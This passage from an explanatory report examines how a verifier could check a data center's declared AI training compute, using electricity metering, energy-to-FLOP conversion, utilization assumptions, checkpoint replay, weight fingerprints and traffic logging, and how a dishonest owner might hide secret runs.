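The owner of a data center would have at least as much reason to avoid a shutdown, so an agreement on AI compute would need to give the verifier a right to test the meters. AEMO also suggests testing during planned outages, and a verifier could do the same when the owner takes servers offline for maintenance.

### From joules to operations

Baker and colleagues propose counting operations by multiplying the chips' power by their efficiency and adding up the result over time:

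operations = ∫ P(t) × η(M(t)) dt

P is power in watts, or joules per second, and η is the number of operations per joule. M is everything the verifier can measure that affects efficiency, such as temperature, cooling and wear. If η were 5 × 10^11, a chip drawing 700 watts for an hour would use 2.5 million joules and perform about 1.3 × 10^18 operations.

η is not constant. Heat gives a good count of the fissions in a reactor, but the energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the operation and on the chip's state.

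A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and every switch charges or discharges a tiny capacitance. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power as:

P = r × F + P0

r = α × (C / N) × V²

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy used per operation, and P0 is the power the chip draws whether or not it computes. In the second line, C is the capacitance of the chip's circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, N is the number of operations per cycle, and V is the voltage. Clock speed does not appear in the formula for r, but a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and r rises with the square of the voltage.

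Kimpson and colleagues measured the cost of an operation on an A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100. They ran matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI models, in 60 combinations of number format, data values and the place where the chip kept its data. The table gives the ratio between the highest and lowest energy per operation when only one factor changes:

| Factor | Highest ÷ lowest | Reason |
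|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Shorter numbers need less circuitry, and the chip handles more of them per cycle |
| Data values | 1.88 | Bits that stay the same do not switch transistors |
| Place of the data | 1.04 | Data from farther away passes through more circuits |
| Clock speed and voltage | about 1.5 | Assumed from typical voltage ranges, not measured |

Together, the three measured factors changed the energy used from 0.79 picojoules (pJ, or 10^-12 joules) for 8-bit whole numbers to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit numbers, a ratio of 25. The small effect of data location probably doesn't apply to all AI work. Matrix multiplication reuses each piece of data many times, and Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect for jobs that spend most of their time fetching data from memory.

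Overhead power varies too. The idle A100 drew as little as 63 watts before any program had started and as much as 96 watts just after heavy work. Part of this overhead is leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they aren't switching, and it increases with temperature. The weather can also affect a chip's speed. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its Llama 3 training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

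Knowing the number format narrows the range considerably. For 16-bit numbers, the A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. But even this range is too wide to rule out a secret run at the model site. The site's chips alone draw 70 MW, or 5.4 × 10^14 joules over 90 days. If they were as efficient as the A100, they could have performed between 2.5 × 10^26 and 4.9 × 10^26 16-bit operations. The declared 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP falls within that range, but so would the declared work plus a secret run of 10^26 FLOP.

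Even a perfect conversion from energy to FLOP would give hardware FLOP, which include repeated operations, whereas the owner declares model FLOP, which exclude them. Training jobs often repeat calculations because storing the results would take too much memory, so a site can use more energy than its model FLOP would require even when its declaration is accurate. Baker and colleagues propose capping the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. They note that the two figures are normally equal for inference.

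They also think the verifier may be able to model a chip's efficiency on any given workload with small errors, which would help it check declared jobs. For the rest of the energy, the verifier might have only a list of possible operation counts, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was running a finished model. The owner would then have to produce results that match one of them.

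### Is there a minimum energy for computing?

Physics does set a minimum cost for one step in computing. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

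A verifier could calculate the number of erased bits from the heat if chips operated close to this limit, but they use far more energy. If a 16-bit operation erased 1,000 bits, the limit would be 2.9 × 10^-18 joules, and the lowest-energy 16-bit operation on the A100 took about 380,000 times as much. Nearly all of the energy goes into charging capacitances at a voltage high enough for the circuits to work reliably, and the amount depends on the chip's design.

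Landauer's limit sets a maximum on the number of operations, but it is too high to be useful. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the model site's electricity would be enough for 3.8 × 10^32 operations, about half a million times what its chips could perform at peak speed. The limit also applies to erasing bits rather than to arithmetic, so a computer that erased fewer bits could in principle do the same arithmetic with less energy.

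### Estimating training FLOP on two V100s

A verifier therefore has to find the conversion factor by experiment. Scher and Thiergart considered it unclear how closely a chip's power draw tracks the share of its peak speed in use. In 2026, a researcher tested this on two V100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017 and companies once used to train leading models. The researcher wanted to estimate the FLOP in a training job without seeing its code.

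The two chips trained language models together. Each held a full copy of the model, and after every step they averaged their updates over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. The models were small and trained on random tokens, since the test needed realistic arithmetic but not a useful result. The researcher started with 91 configurations, which varied in model size and shape, text length and the number of sequences per step. The researcher dropped three that kept the chips busy less than 80% of the time and ran the other 88 ten times each, all with 16-bit numbers.

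During each run, software recorded the power drawn by both chips, the share of time their memory was active, and the amount of data crossing NVLink. A standard programming tool calculated the true number of FLOP from the sizes of the matrices. For example, multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix counts as 2 × m × k × n FLOP.

The first estimator was linear:

FLOP = (net energy − memory energy − NVLink energy − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per FLOP

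Net energy is the energy the chips used above their idle level. The memory and NVLink terms are each the amount of data moved multiplied by a fixed amount of energy per terabyte. The researcher fitted the constants on a random two-thirds of the configurations, tested the formula on the remaining third, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

| Estimator | Median error on configurations not used for fitting |
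|---|---|
| Linear: power, memory and NVLink | 15.1% |
| Linear: power and memory | 15.1% |
| Linear: power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.4% |

Adding the memory and NVLink signals to power made the linear estimate slightly worse. This is convenient for a verifier, because power is much easier to measure from outside a chip than memory activity. The neural network had two layers of 32 units and used all three signals, several ratios between them, and the duration of the job, so its better result does not show that power alone could reach 10.4%. Two versions of the network, one that estimated the FLOP directly and one that corrected the power-only estimate, had the same median error.

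The estimates are useful for checking the rough size of an ordinary training job. But the median error was 10.4%, so half the errors were larger. In an earlier version of the test, on a much smaller Nvidia computer, the error had stayed below 10%. When the researcher deliberately altered the workloads, the estimates were up to 41% too low.

The setup also avoided several difficulties of a real data center. The researcher fitted and tested the estimator on the same two chips, and the power readings came from the chips' own sensors, which a verifier might not trust. Every job was training and used the same number format, so the test left out the factor that caused the largest differences on the A100. Newer chips offer more formats than the V100, and large clusters use more energy for communication.

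### Newer chips and a dishonest owner

Kimpson and colleagues used a newer chip and asked a harder question: how much hidden work could a power reading fail to rule out if the owner was trying to hide it? They split the energy into three parts:

total energy = declared operations × their cost + hidden operations × their cost + overhead energy

The verifier knows the total energy used and, if other checks have confirmed the declared work, the number of declared operations. The energy per declared operation, the energy per hidden operation and the overhead are uncertain. The verifier therefore can't rule out hidden work when the energy it would use could instead have gone to energy-intensive declared work.

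The result is a fraction of the work the machine could do at peak speed over the whole period. Even after checking the number format of the declared work, the verifier cannot use power measurements to rule out hidden work up to a limit that lies between 0.41 and 1.16 of that capacity. Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated the lower figure on an A100. The upper figure comes from a calculation that resolves every uncertainty in the owner's favor, a combination that may not be possible on a real chip. The upper figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work.

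Extra information narrows the range considerably. The verifier could repeat the declared jobs on its own chips and measure the energy they use. On four A100s of the same model, the measured energy agreed to within 2% to 3%. Kimpson and colleagues also consider the case where the hidden work must resemble the AI calculations they tested and the overhead power is better known. With all of these restrictions, the upper figure falls to 0.059.

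Repeating the jobs helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the owner's chips ran them. Without that knowledge, the upper figure stays near 1. No method for checking the clock speed from outside the chip is ready for use. An antenna next to the rack might pick it up, but Kimpson and colleagues leave that to later work.

These measurements also come from single chips, using each chip's own energy counter. Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out a version for a whole data center, where the owner can choose how to spread the work among many chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external sensor on a newer H200 to check whether the current matched the declared kind of work, not to count operations.

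### How much could the model site hide?

The model site shows how much larger the conversion error is than the metering error. The last column gives the amount of work at 40% MFU over 90 days that corresponds to each error:

| Source of error | Size | Equivalent in chips | Equivalent in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0.5 electricity meter | 0.5% | 500 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Cooling water, 0.1°C error in a 10°C rise | 1% | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
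| V100 neural network, median error | 10.4% | 10,400 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| V100 power-only estimate, median error | 12.9% | 12,900 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would add 3.2% to the declared work. To detect it, the verifier would need an estimate of total FLOP with a standard deviation of about 1%, under the rule that the smallest detectable loss is about 3.3 standard deviations. If the neural network's errors followed a normal distribution, a median error of 10.4% would mean a standard deviation of about 15%. The verifier could then reliably detect hidden work only if it came to at least half the declared work, or about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

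Errors on many different jobs might partly cancel. But if the conversion factor is wrong for a whole type of work, the error stays the same for all 90 days. Kimpson and colleagues' best case, applied to the whole site, would still leave an uncertainty of 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is several times the European Union's threshold but less than half of California's.

Better electricity meters would therefore not help much. Replacing a class 0.5 meter with a class 0.2 meter would reduce the first error in the table from 500 chips to 200 but would not change the conversion error.

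Power readings are better for checking claims about large amounts of idle capacity. Suppose the owner says that half the chips were idle throughout the 90 days, and that an idle chip with its share of other equipment draws a quarter of its normal power. The site should then draw about 88 MW. If the meter shows 140 MW, the owner has to explain the extra 52 MW, which is too large to be a plausible metering error.

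## Can the operations performed be balanced?

The closest equivalent of a nuclear material balance would compare the operations a site's chips could have performed with those its declared jobs account for. A verifier cannot convert power readings into operations precisely enough for this comparison, so the main proposals calculate how many chip-hours or operations the declared jobs needed.

### From bookkeeping to a balance

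"Compute accounting" originally meant something simpler. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used the term for bookkeeping and wanted standards like those of financial accounting, so that companies could track compute across departments and cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) defined it as estimating how much compute one customer used on a particular cluster.

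A cloud provider can estimate how many operations a customer performed by multiplying the peak speed of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed utilization, or by using readings from the chips, such as how busy their cores were. Either way, the result is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have split the compute among several. An upper limit is enough to enforce a reporting threshold, because if everything a customer did on a cluster adds up to less than 10^26 FLOP, no single job there reached 10^26.

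Baker and colleagues use the term for the comparison of sources and uses described earlier, and they note the change of meaning. This change reverses which errors are dangerous. A regulator enforcing a threshold can safely overestimate the compute a customer's job uses, but a verifier who overestimates the compute that declared jobs needed could miss hidden work.

### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

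Both sides of the balance must count the same operations. This is difficult in training because owners declare model FLOP, while the chips perform hardware FLOP, which include repeated operations.

For each token, training runs the model forward, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and then works backward to adjust the parameters, which takes about 4. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but engineers often discard some of these to save memory and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the total by a third, from about 6 FLOP per parameter to about 8.

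Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP is more than repeating the forward pass once would add, so the chips must have repeated other work too. The developer in this example is honest, but a dishonest one could claim the same amount of repetition, avoid most of it, and use the extra FLOP for something else.

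Engineers therefore distinguish MFU from hardware FLOP utilization (HFU), which divides hardware FLOP by the peak. If the model site repeated every forward pass, its MFU would be 40% and its HFU 53%.

### Option A: convert declared work into chip-hours

In the first of Baker and colleagues' three methods, the verifier counts active chip-hours instead of hardware FLOP, for example with electricity meters on the servers' power supplies, and compares them with the chip-hours that the declared work should have taken. As in the formula given earlier, the expected chip-hours are the declared model FLOP divided by the product of the peak FLOP per chip-hour and an assumed MFU.

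An assumption that is too high leaves an honest owner with unexplained chip-hours, as in the earlier example. One that is too low lets an owner hide computation. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% at the model site but the engineers can reach 50%. The formula then allows more chip-hours than the declared work needs. The excess is a fifth of the site's chip-hours, enough to perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in secret.

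The verifier could base the assumption on what other developers have achieved with similar jobs and chips, or on a theoretical model of the job. Baker and colleagues expect a substantial error to remain in either case. They also suggest watching for unexpected changes in power draw or data traffic, since a new algorithm that raised MFU might change these too.

The peak rate is a second assumption. If a chipmaker colluded with the owner and understated a chip's speed, the formula would account for too many chip-hours. The verifier could test the chip against a known one, or take it apart layer by layer and examine its circuits.

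### What utilization do owners reach?

Baker and colleagues cite utilization figures from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language model training.

Three recent sources suggest that an owner's engineering matters as much as its chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model from Reflection AI, an American startup. The Information obtained a figure for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from a person who had seen an internal memo. *Neurograf v1* (2026) covers a family of Romanian language models of different sizes, all trained on the same four chips.

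| Training | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | Up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| Beam, steady running | Not stated here | 21% |
| Beam, including warm-up after restarts | Not stated here | 18% |
| xAI, over several weeks | About 500,000 Nvidia chips | 11% |
| Neurograf, 160 million parameters | 4 H100s | 12.4% |
| Neurograf, 3.2 billion parameters | 4 H100s | 51.9% |
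| Neurograf, 6 billion parameters | 4 H100s | 41.8% |

A researcher at a rival company called xAI's figure appallingly low, but told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. If a verifier assumed an MFU of 50% for everyone, an owner with an MFU of 11% could account for only 22% of its chip-hours, even if it had declared every job. In the Neurograf figures, MFU varied fourfold with model size, so a single assumption would not work even for one set of chips.

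MFU varies even more in inference. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and an H100 reads about 3.4 terabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, that is 1.7 trillion parameters a second. Each parameter requires 2 FLOP, so a chip serving a single user performs 3.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 0.3% of its peak. If the chip serves 100 users at once, it can use each parameter 100 times after reading it, and MFU can rise to about 30%. Serving more users at once usually slows each user's answers, so an honest owner may have good reasons to accept a low MFU.

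Software can also raise the figure very quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that the output per chip of AMD's MI355X, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rose 110-fold in 26 days on unchanged hardware. An owner who secretly achieved such an improvement and kept declaring the same output would need less than 1% of its previous chips to produce it. The verifier would therefore have to update its assumptions within weeks.

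### Downtime

Chips that are waiting for a restart also take up chip-hours. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses a relation that adds this to option A, in which chip-hours are proportional to:

model FLOP ÷ (MFU × goodput)

Goodput is the share of time in which the chips make lasting progress. A run with 40% model FLOPs utilization (MFU) and 95% goodput takes about 5% more chip-hours than the same run would without interruptions.

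Erben and colleagues report that failures interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training about every three hours but reduced utilization by only an estimated 1%, or just under two minutes per failure. With 100,000 chips, they expect a failure about every 30 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole model site for the same length of time, the site would lose 6% of its chip-hours, or 13 million in 90 days. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% MFU would need 6.9 million chip-hours, about half of that loss.

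Restarts can take much more time than this. The difference between 21% and 18% in Reflection AI's figures means that warm-up after restarts took up about a seventh of the chips' productive time. A verifier who used the 18% figure and then allowed separately for the same restarts would count them twice, crediting the owner with more lost chip-hours than it actually had. Downtime therefore needs its own evidence from the time when the chips stopped.

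### Option B: cap the repeated operations

Option B compares operations instead of chip-hours. The verifier estimates the total hardware FLOP from sensors, making a deliberately high estimate, and compares it with:

hardware FLOP explained = declared model FLOP × allowed ratio of HFU to MFU

The strictest ratio is 1, which allows no repetition. If the verifier allowed a ratio of 4/3, the model site's declared 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would account for 4.1 × 10^26 hardware FLOP. An owner who stored all the intermediate results instead of recalculating them could then hide about 10^26 FLOP, roughly California's threshold. If the verifier allowed only a ratio of 1 and the owner did repeat every forward pass, the same 10^26 FLOP would look like hidden work.

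Baker and colleagues propose a cap that would solve this by setting the ratio by rule, so it wouldn't have to be estimated. A ratio of 1 would make training considerably less efficient but would reduce the efficiency of inference only slightly.

The hardware FLOP estimate is also vulnerable, because the same sensor readings may fit several jobs. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. The readings from the first server fit either 100 FLOP of job A or 200 FLOP of job B. The readings from the second fit either 200 FLOP of job A or 100 FLOP of job B. The owner declares 100 FLOP of A on the first server and 100 FLOP of B on the second, but actually did 200 FLOP of B on the first and 200 FLOP of A on the second. The owner can then produce real results for everything declared while hiding half the work. The remedy is to reject any declaration in which swapping the jobs between the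 servers would have produced more of both.

Counters inside the chips could replace the sensors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes secure hardware that counts the FLOP each chip performs and adds up the counts across a cluster. This would remove most of the error in the hardware total, if the counters resisted tampering. The verifier would still need a ratio to tell repeated operations from undeclared ones.

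For training, a verifier cannot simply run both options A and B and trust whichever is stricter, because their assumptions conflict. Option A assumes the highest practical MFU, which often requires some recomputation, while the strictest version of option B assumes no recomputation.

### Option C: recognize the job

In option C, the verifier again counts active chip-hours, but tries to recognize what the chips were doing:

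chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose physical signature matches a verified job

A signature is a pattern over time in measurements such as power draw or the data entering and leaving a server. The verifier can learn the expected signature by running the declared job on similar chips that it trusts, or the owner can calculate it from a detailed model of the job.

The verifier must assume that a matching hour contained only the declared job, though it need not assume an MFU. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might compress a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature. The owner could, for example, speed up the declared training by 10% and use the saved time to run training steps for a second, similar model. Nobody knows how practical this is. Baker and colleagues recommend testing such attacks and, if any work, adding measurements that would expose them. Conversely, a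 software update can change the signature of an honest owner's job even when the job is otherwise the same.

To get better reference data, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector read the code while the site runs its usual permitted jobs, and record the power draw and network traffic. The inspector could use the recordings to train a classifier, and would need to see the code again only when the measurements changed. This makes the verifier's task easier but requires the owner to reveal its code, at least temporarily.

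Published classifiers do fairly well when users cooperate. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that one was 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs with ten different model architectures. But researchers mostly ran these jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware. And 5% of the model site's chip-hours is 10.8 million, more than the smaller secret run needs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an owner could also disguise a job's utilization pattern at an extra cost of perhaps 20%, which a government could afford.

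The verifier can also establish that some chips were not part of a large training run without finding out what they did. Many servers training a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while a server that answers users mainly sends and receives text. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. This argument does not depend on MFU or recomputation, but it does not rule out secret inference, and it becomes weaker as developers learn to train with less communication.

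### Counting the declared FLOP

Options A and B both depend on the declared model FLOP, which the verifier should not take on trust. One check is to calculate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, using the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For Llama 3.1, Erben and colleagues compare the result of this rule, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that allows for longer texts. The simple result is about 6% lower.

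The parameter count must include only the parameters that a model uses for each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. Reflection AI trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, so this stage took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 501 billion parameters for every token would have taken 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An owner who misrepresented the architecture could inflate its declared work by a factor of 21.

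A second way to count operations is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend this hardware-based method for regulators because it is simple and reveals less about the model. They suggest comparing the result with the count based on parameters. The two counts usually agree within a factor of two, and a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence that a developer had broken the rules.

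In a compute balance, however, declaring the hardware-based figure is useless because it makes the calculation circular, just as an MFU taken from the site's own totals does.

The hardware-based method can also be very uncertain when utilization is unknown. After the first stage of training, Reflection AI used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. At a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, the chips could have performed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Much of this training is text generation, so utilization may have been low. At 5% utilization the total would be 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 20% it would be 1.3 × 10^25, which by itself exceeds the European Union's threshold.

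### Running part of the job again

Even a correct calculation shows only how much work a job would take, not that the job took place. To check that it did, the verifier can repeat part of the job. During training, the owner regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, and keeps the data, code and settings. The verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, loads the first on chips that both sides trust, runs the training steps in between, and compares the result with the second.

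Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and the owner invented 10% of them. Checking 30 random intervals would find at least one false one 96% of the time, but would use 3% of the original compute. For a run the size of Llama 3.1, this check would take 1,000 H100s about a month at 40% MFU. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the compute needed for each check but requires more storage.

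Random checks are much less effective against an owner who joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one. Only the interval at the join is false, and checking 30 of 1,000 intervals would find it just 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every interval. For example, these could check that the parameters don't change abruptly and that the model remembers best the data it has just seen. Baker and colleagues would also require owners to start from verifiably random parameters and to shuffle the data in a verifiably random order, so that nobody could design the data to produce a chosen result. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defenses, and shuffling doesn't work when the model generates its own training data as it learns.

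For inference, the verifier can recompute a random sample of answers and compare them with the originals. The comparison can be exact if the owner records the random seeds and how requests were grouped, and if both sides round numbers the same way and add them in the same order. Chips round after each addition, so adding in a different order can change the result slightly.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that repeating 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do this in about an hour at peak speed. This would be about a hundred-thousandth of the daily compute of a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many different models. A larger sample with much longer texts would still take less than 0.2% of that daily compute.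 If one answer in 1,000 were false, a random sample of 3,200 would contain at least one false answer 96% of the time.

These checks confirm results, but a compute balance also depends on how much work went into them. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to inflate the declared work while still producing correct results:

| Trick | Defense |
|---|---|
| Claim to have run the same job more often than it really ran | Look for duplicates and limit how many the owner may declare |
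| Submit code with useless calculations that the chips never performed | Search the code for calculations that do not affect the result, and check whether the model is as good as its compute implies |
| Predict a model's answers with a cheaper method | Require the intermediate results to match as well |

They consider useless calculations the hardest of these to detect. A verifier who runs code padded with them gets the right answer and an inflated operation count. As a precaution, the verifier can ask for two versions of the code, one that is easy to examine and one that runs at the speed the owner claims, and check that they give nearly the same results.

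A developer could mislabel its jobs, too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a developer that claims to use 80% of its data center for inference and 20% for training, when the whole site is working on a single training run. At the model site, the owner would declare a training run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the real one used 3.1 × 10^26. The totals would match, so only a check of the individual jobs could expose the lie. The developer could also declare one long run as several unrelated shorter ones.

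### Jobs other than AI

AI chips can also simulate the weather, model molecules, render graphics or mine cryptocurrency. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter and the usual MFU figures do not apply to these jobs. Many scientific programs use 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia lists the H100's peak 64-bit rate as about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate. A verifier who applied option A with the 16-bit rate and an assumed MFU of 40% could account for only about a sixth of a simulation's chip-hours, even if it ran at the chip's full 64-bit speed. For these jobs, the verifier has to use the right peak rate or count chip-hours directly.

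The simplest solution is to keep such work off the AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest owners could move it to ordinary processors, or replace a simulation with a neural network that does the same task, so that the checks for AI apply. Otherwise, the verifier can treat a simulation much like a training run. The owner saves the simulation's state at intervals, and the verifier recalculates a random sample of those intervals. If a program examines many separate items, such as possible drugs, the verifier can repeat the work for a sample of them. For work that isn't secret, an inspector can look at the code and data.

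Cryptocurrency mining is unusually easy to verify. A miner searches for a number that makes a mathematical function produce a rare result, and anyone can check the answer with a single calculation. Scher and Thiergart note that the rarity of the result indicates how much work the search took. No comparable method yet exists for AI training, so verifiers have to repeat parts of the training.

### How the law counts training compute

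Current law allows much larger errors than a compute balance could. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act let developers estimate training compute by any method, but they must believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the act's rules for general-purpose models.

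The 30% margin allows for the difficulty of estimating compute before training is complete. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might therefore have trained a model with 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. That error is tolerable when deciding which models need extra safeguards. But 30% of the model site's declared work is 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for nine secret runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

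The guidelines also leave out some of the work that chips do:

| Compute | Does it count toward a model's total? |
|---|---|
| Operations that directly update the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |
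| Training a larger model whose outputs then teach this one | No |
| Recomputing results to save memory | No |

These exclusions may suit a rule about how capable a model is likely to be, but the excluded work still uses chip-hours. If the owner of the model site declared only the compute that counts under the AI Act, all its tests and failed experiments would appear as unexplained capacity. The guidelines also count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although an H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations in an hour.

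Casper, Bailey and Schreier would count more compute. The first of the seven principles they propose in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is that developers should count all the compute a project uses. They argue that leaving out recomputation or abandoned branches of a training run would invite developers to game the rules. Like the Commission, they would allow reasonable estimates, but they would require an itemized account that a verifier could check line by line.

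They would still exempt the compute behind existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. The second exemption is controversial. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. The exemption would not work in a compute balance, since safety training occupies chips like any other job. An owner subject to both kinds of rule would need to keep one account of the compute that legally counts toward each model and another of everything its chips did.

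## Can past use and idle capacity be made to leave evidence?

The checks in the last section apply only to jobs that an owner declares, so the owner can still claim that any other chip-hour was idle. To check this, the verifier needs evidence collected while the chips are running. Some proposals create records of what the chips did. Others test whether a supposedly idle chip has room for other work. With either kind, the verifier can measure the idle term of the compute balance instead of calculating it by subtraction, but only if an idle chip and a chip doing secret work would leave different evidence. Collecting the evidence can also use computing time.

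### Fingerprints of model weights

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips keep a record of the models they train. During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, which change at every step. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause the chip, copy those weights to the owner's storage and compute a hash of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the same file always gives the same one. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with that hash or work out the file from it. The chip would store the hash where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts.

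The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, with its settings, its data in order and its checkpoints. An inspector who reads a hash from a chip could then demand the matching weights and the transcript of the run that produced them. If no declared run produced those weights, the chip has done undeclared work. To protect the owner's secrets, both sides would run these checks on a small, isolated cluster that they both trust.

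An inspector would not have to read every chip. Shavit assumed one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. The chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot of a secret run is then:

q = share of chips in the run × (1 − e^(−0.1 × days))

To detect a secret run with probability p, the inspector must read ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q) randomly chosen chips, where q is the share of the site's chips that hold a snapshot of the run. Suppose 3,200 of the model site's chips spent all 90 days on a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, and nearly all of them held a snapshot. Reading 71 chips from across the site would then give a 90% chance of finding one. If the whole site did the same run in just under three days, a quarter of its chips would hold a snapshot, and reading eight would give the same chance.

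Shavit calculated that 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would require about 232,000 inspections a year to catch runs of about 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The snapshots could also support a compute balance. The model site would save about 900,000 snapshots in 90 days. The more chip time a job takes, the more snapshots it leaves, so the secret run of 10^25 FLOP would account for about 29,000, or 3.2%. An inspector could match a random selection of snapshots to declared jobs and estimate each job's share of the chip time without assuming an MFU.

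Idle time is harder to measure this way, because a snapshot shows what a chip held in memory, not whether it was computing. A chip may keep a model in memory for hours after finishing a job. Shavit's scheme records only model weights, but if the firmware recorded the whole memory and owners had to clear it whenever a chip became idle, empty snapshots would measure idle time directly.

The computing time lost depends on how long each pause lasts. At this rate, some chip at the model site would pause every 8.6 seconds, and if all the chips were training one model together, the others would have to wait. An H100 needs at least 24 milliseconds to read its 80 GB of memory. Pauses of that length would take up 0.3% of the site's computing time, but one-second pauses would take up 12%, more than three times what the secret run needs.

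The scheme also requires a way to prove that a transcript is genuine, which Shavit left as an open problem. Earlier research studied how a model's creator could prove they trained it, when a forger has only the finished model. Here the possible forger is the owner, who knows the real run and might use more compute on the forgery than on the run. As one safeguard, the chip could record a hash of the settings and data before training starts, when nobody can know which weights the snapshots will capture.

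The firmware would still have to distinguish AI training from other programs running on the same chips, and many chips already in use may lack the security features the firmware needs.

### Recording the traffic

Researchers have continued to work on monitoring inside the chip, for example with a small extra chip that watches traffic to the main chip's memory. But rival governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the design or manufacture of these parts, and no known inspection method can fully rule that out. Some later proposals therefore keep the record outside the chips.

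*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data center. All traffic would pass through a gateway that hashes each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The owner would store the traffic itself. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching traffic.

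Each side also needs protection from the other. An optical splitter, fused glass fiber that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else went out. The gateway overwrites the technical fields of the packets with random numbers that both sides generate together, to stop the owner from hiding messages there. Each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, so neither can control the result. The gateway also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries as little information as possible.

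*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the recorded traffic would be checked. The owner adds a manifest stating which hashes belong to which requests. When the verifier chooses a sample, the owner sends the original data into an isolated room inside the data center. The room holds at least three computer systems, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system checks the hashes and runs the requests again, and no result leaves the room unless they agree.

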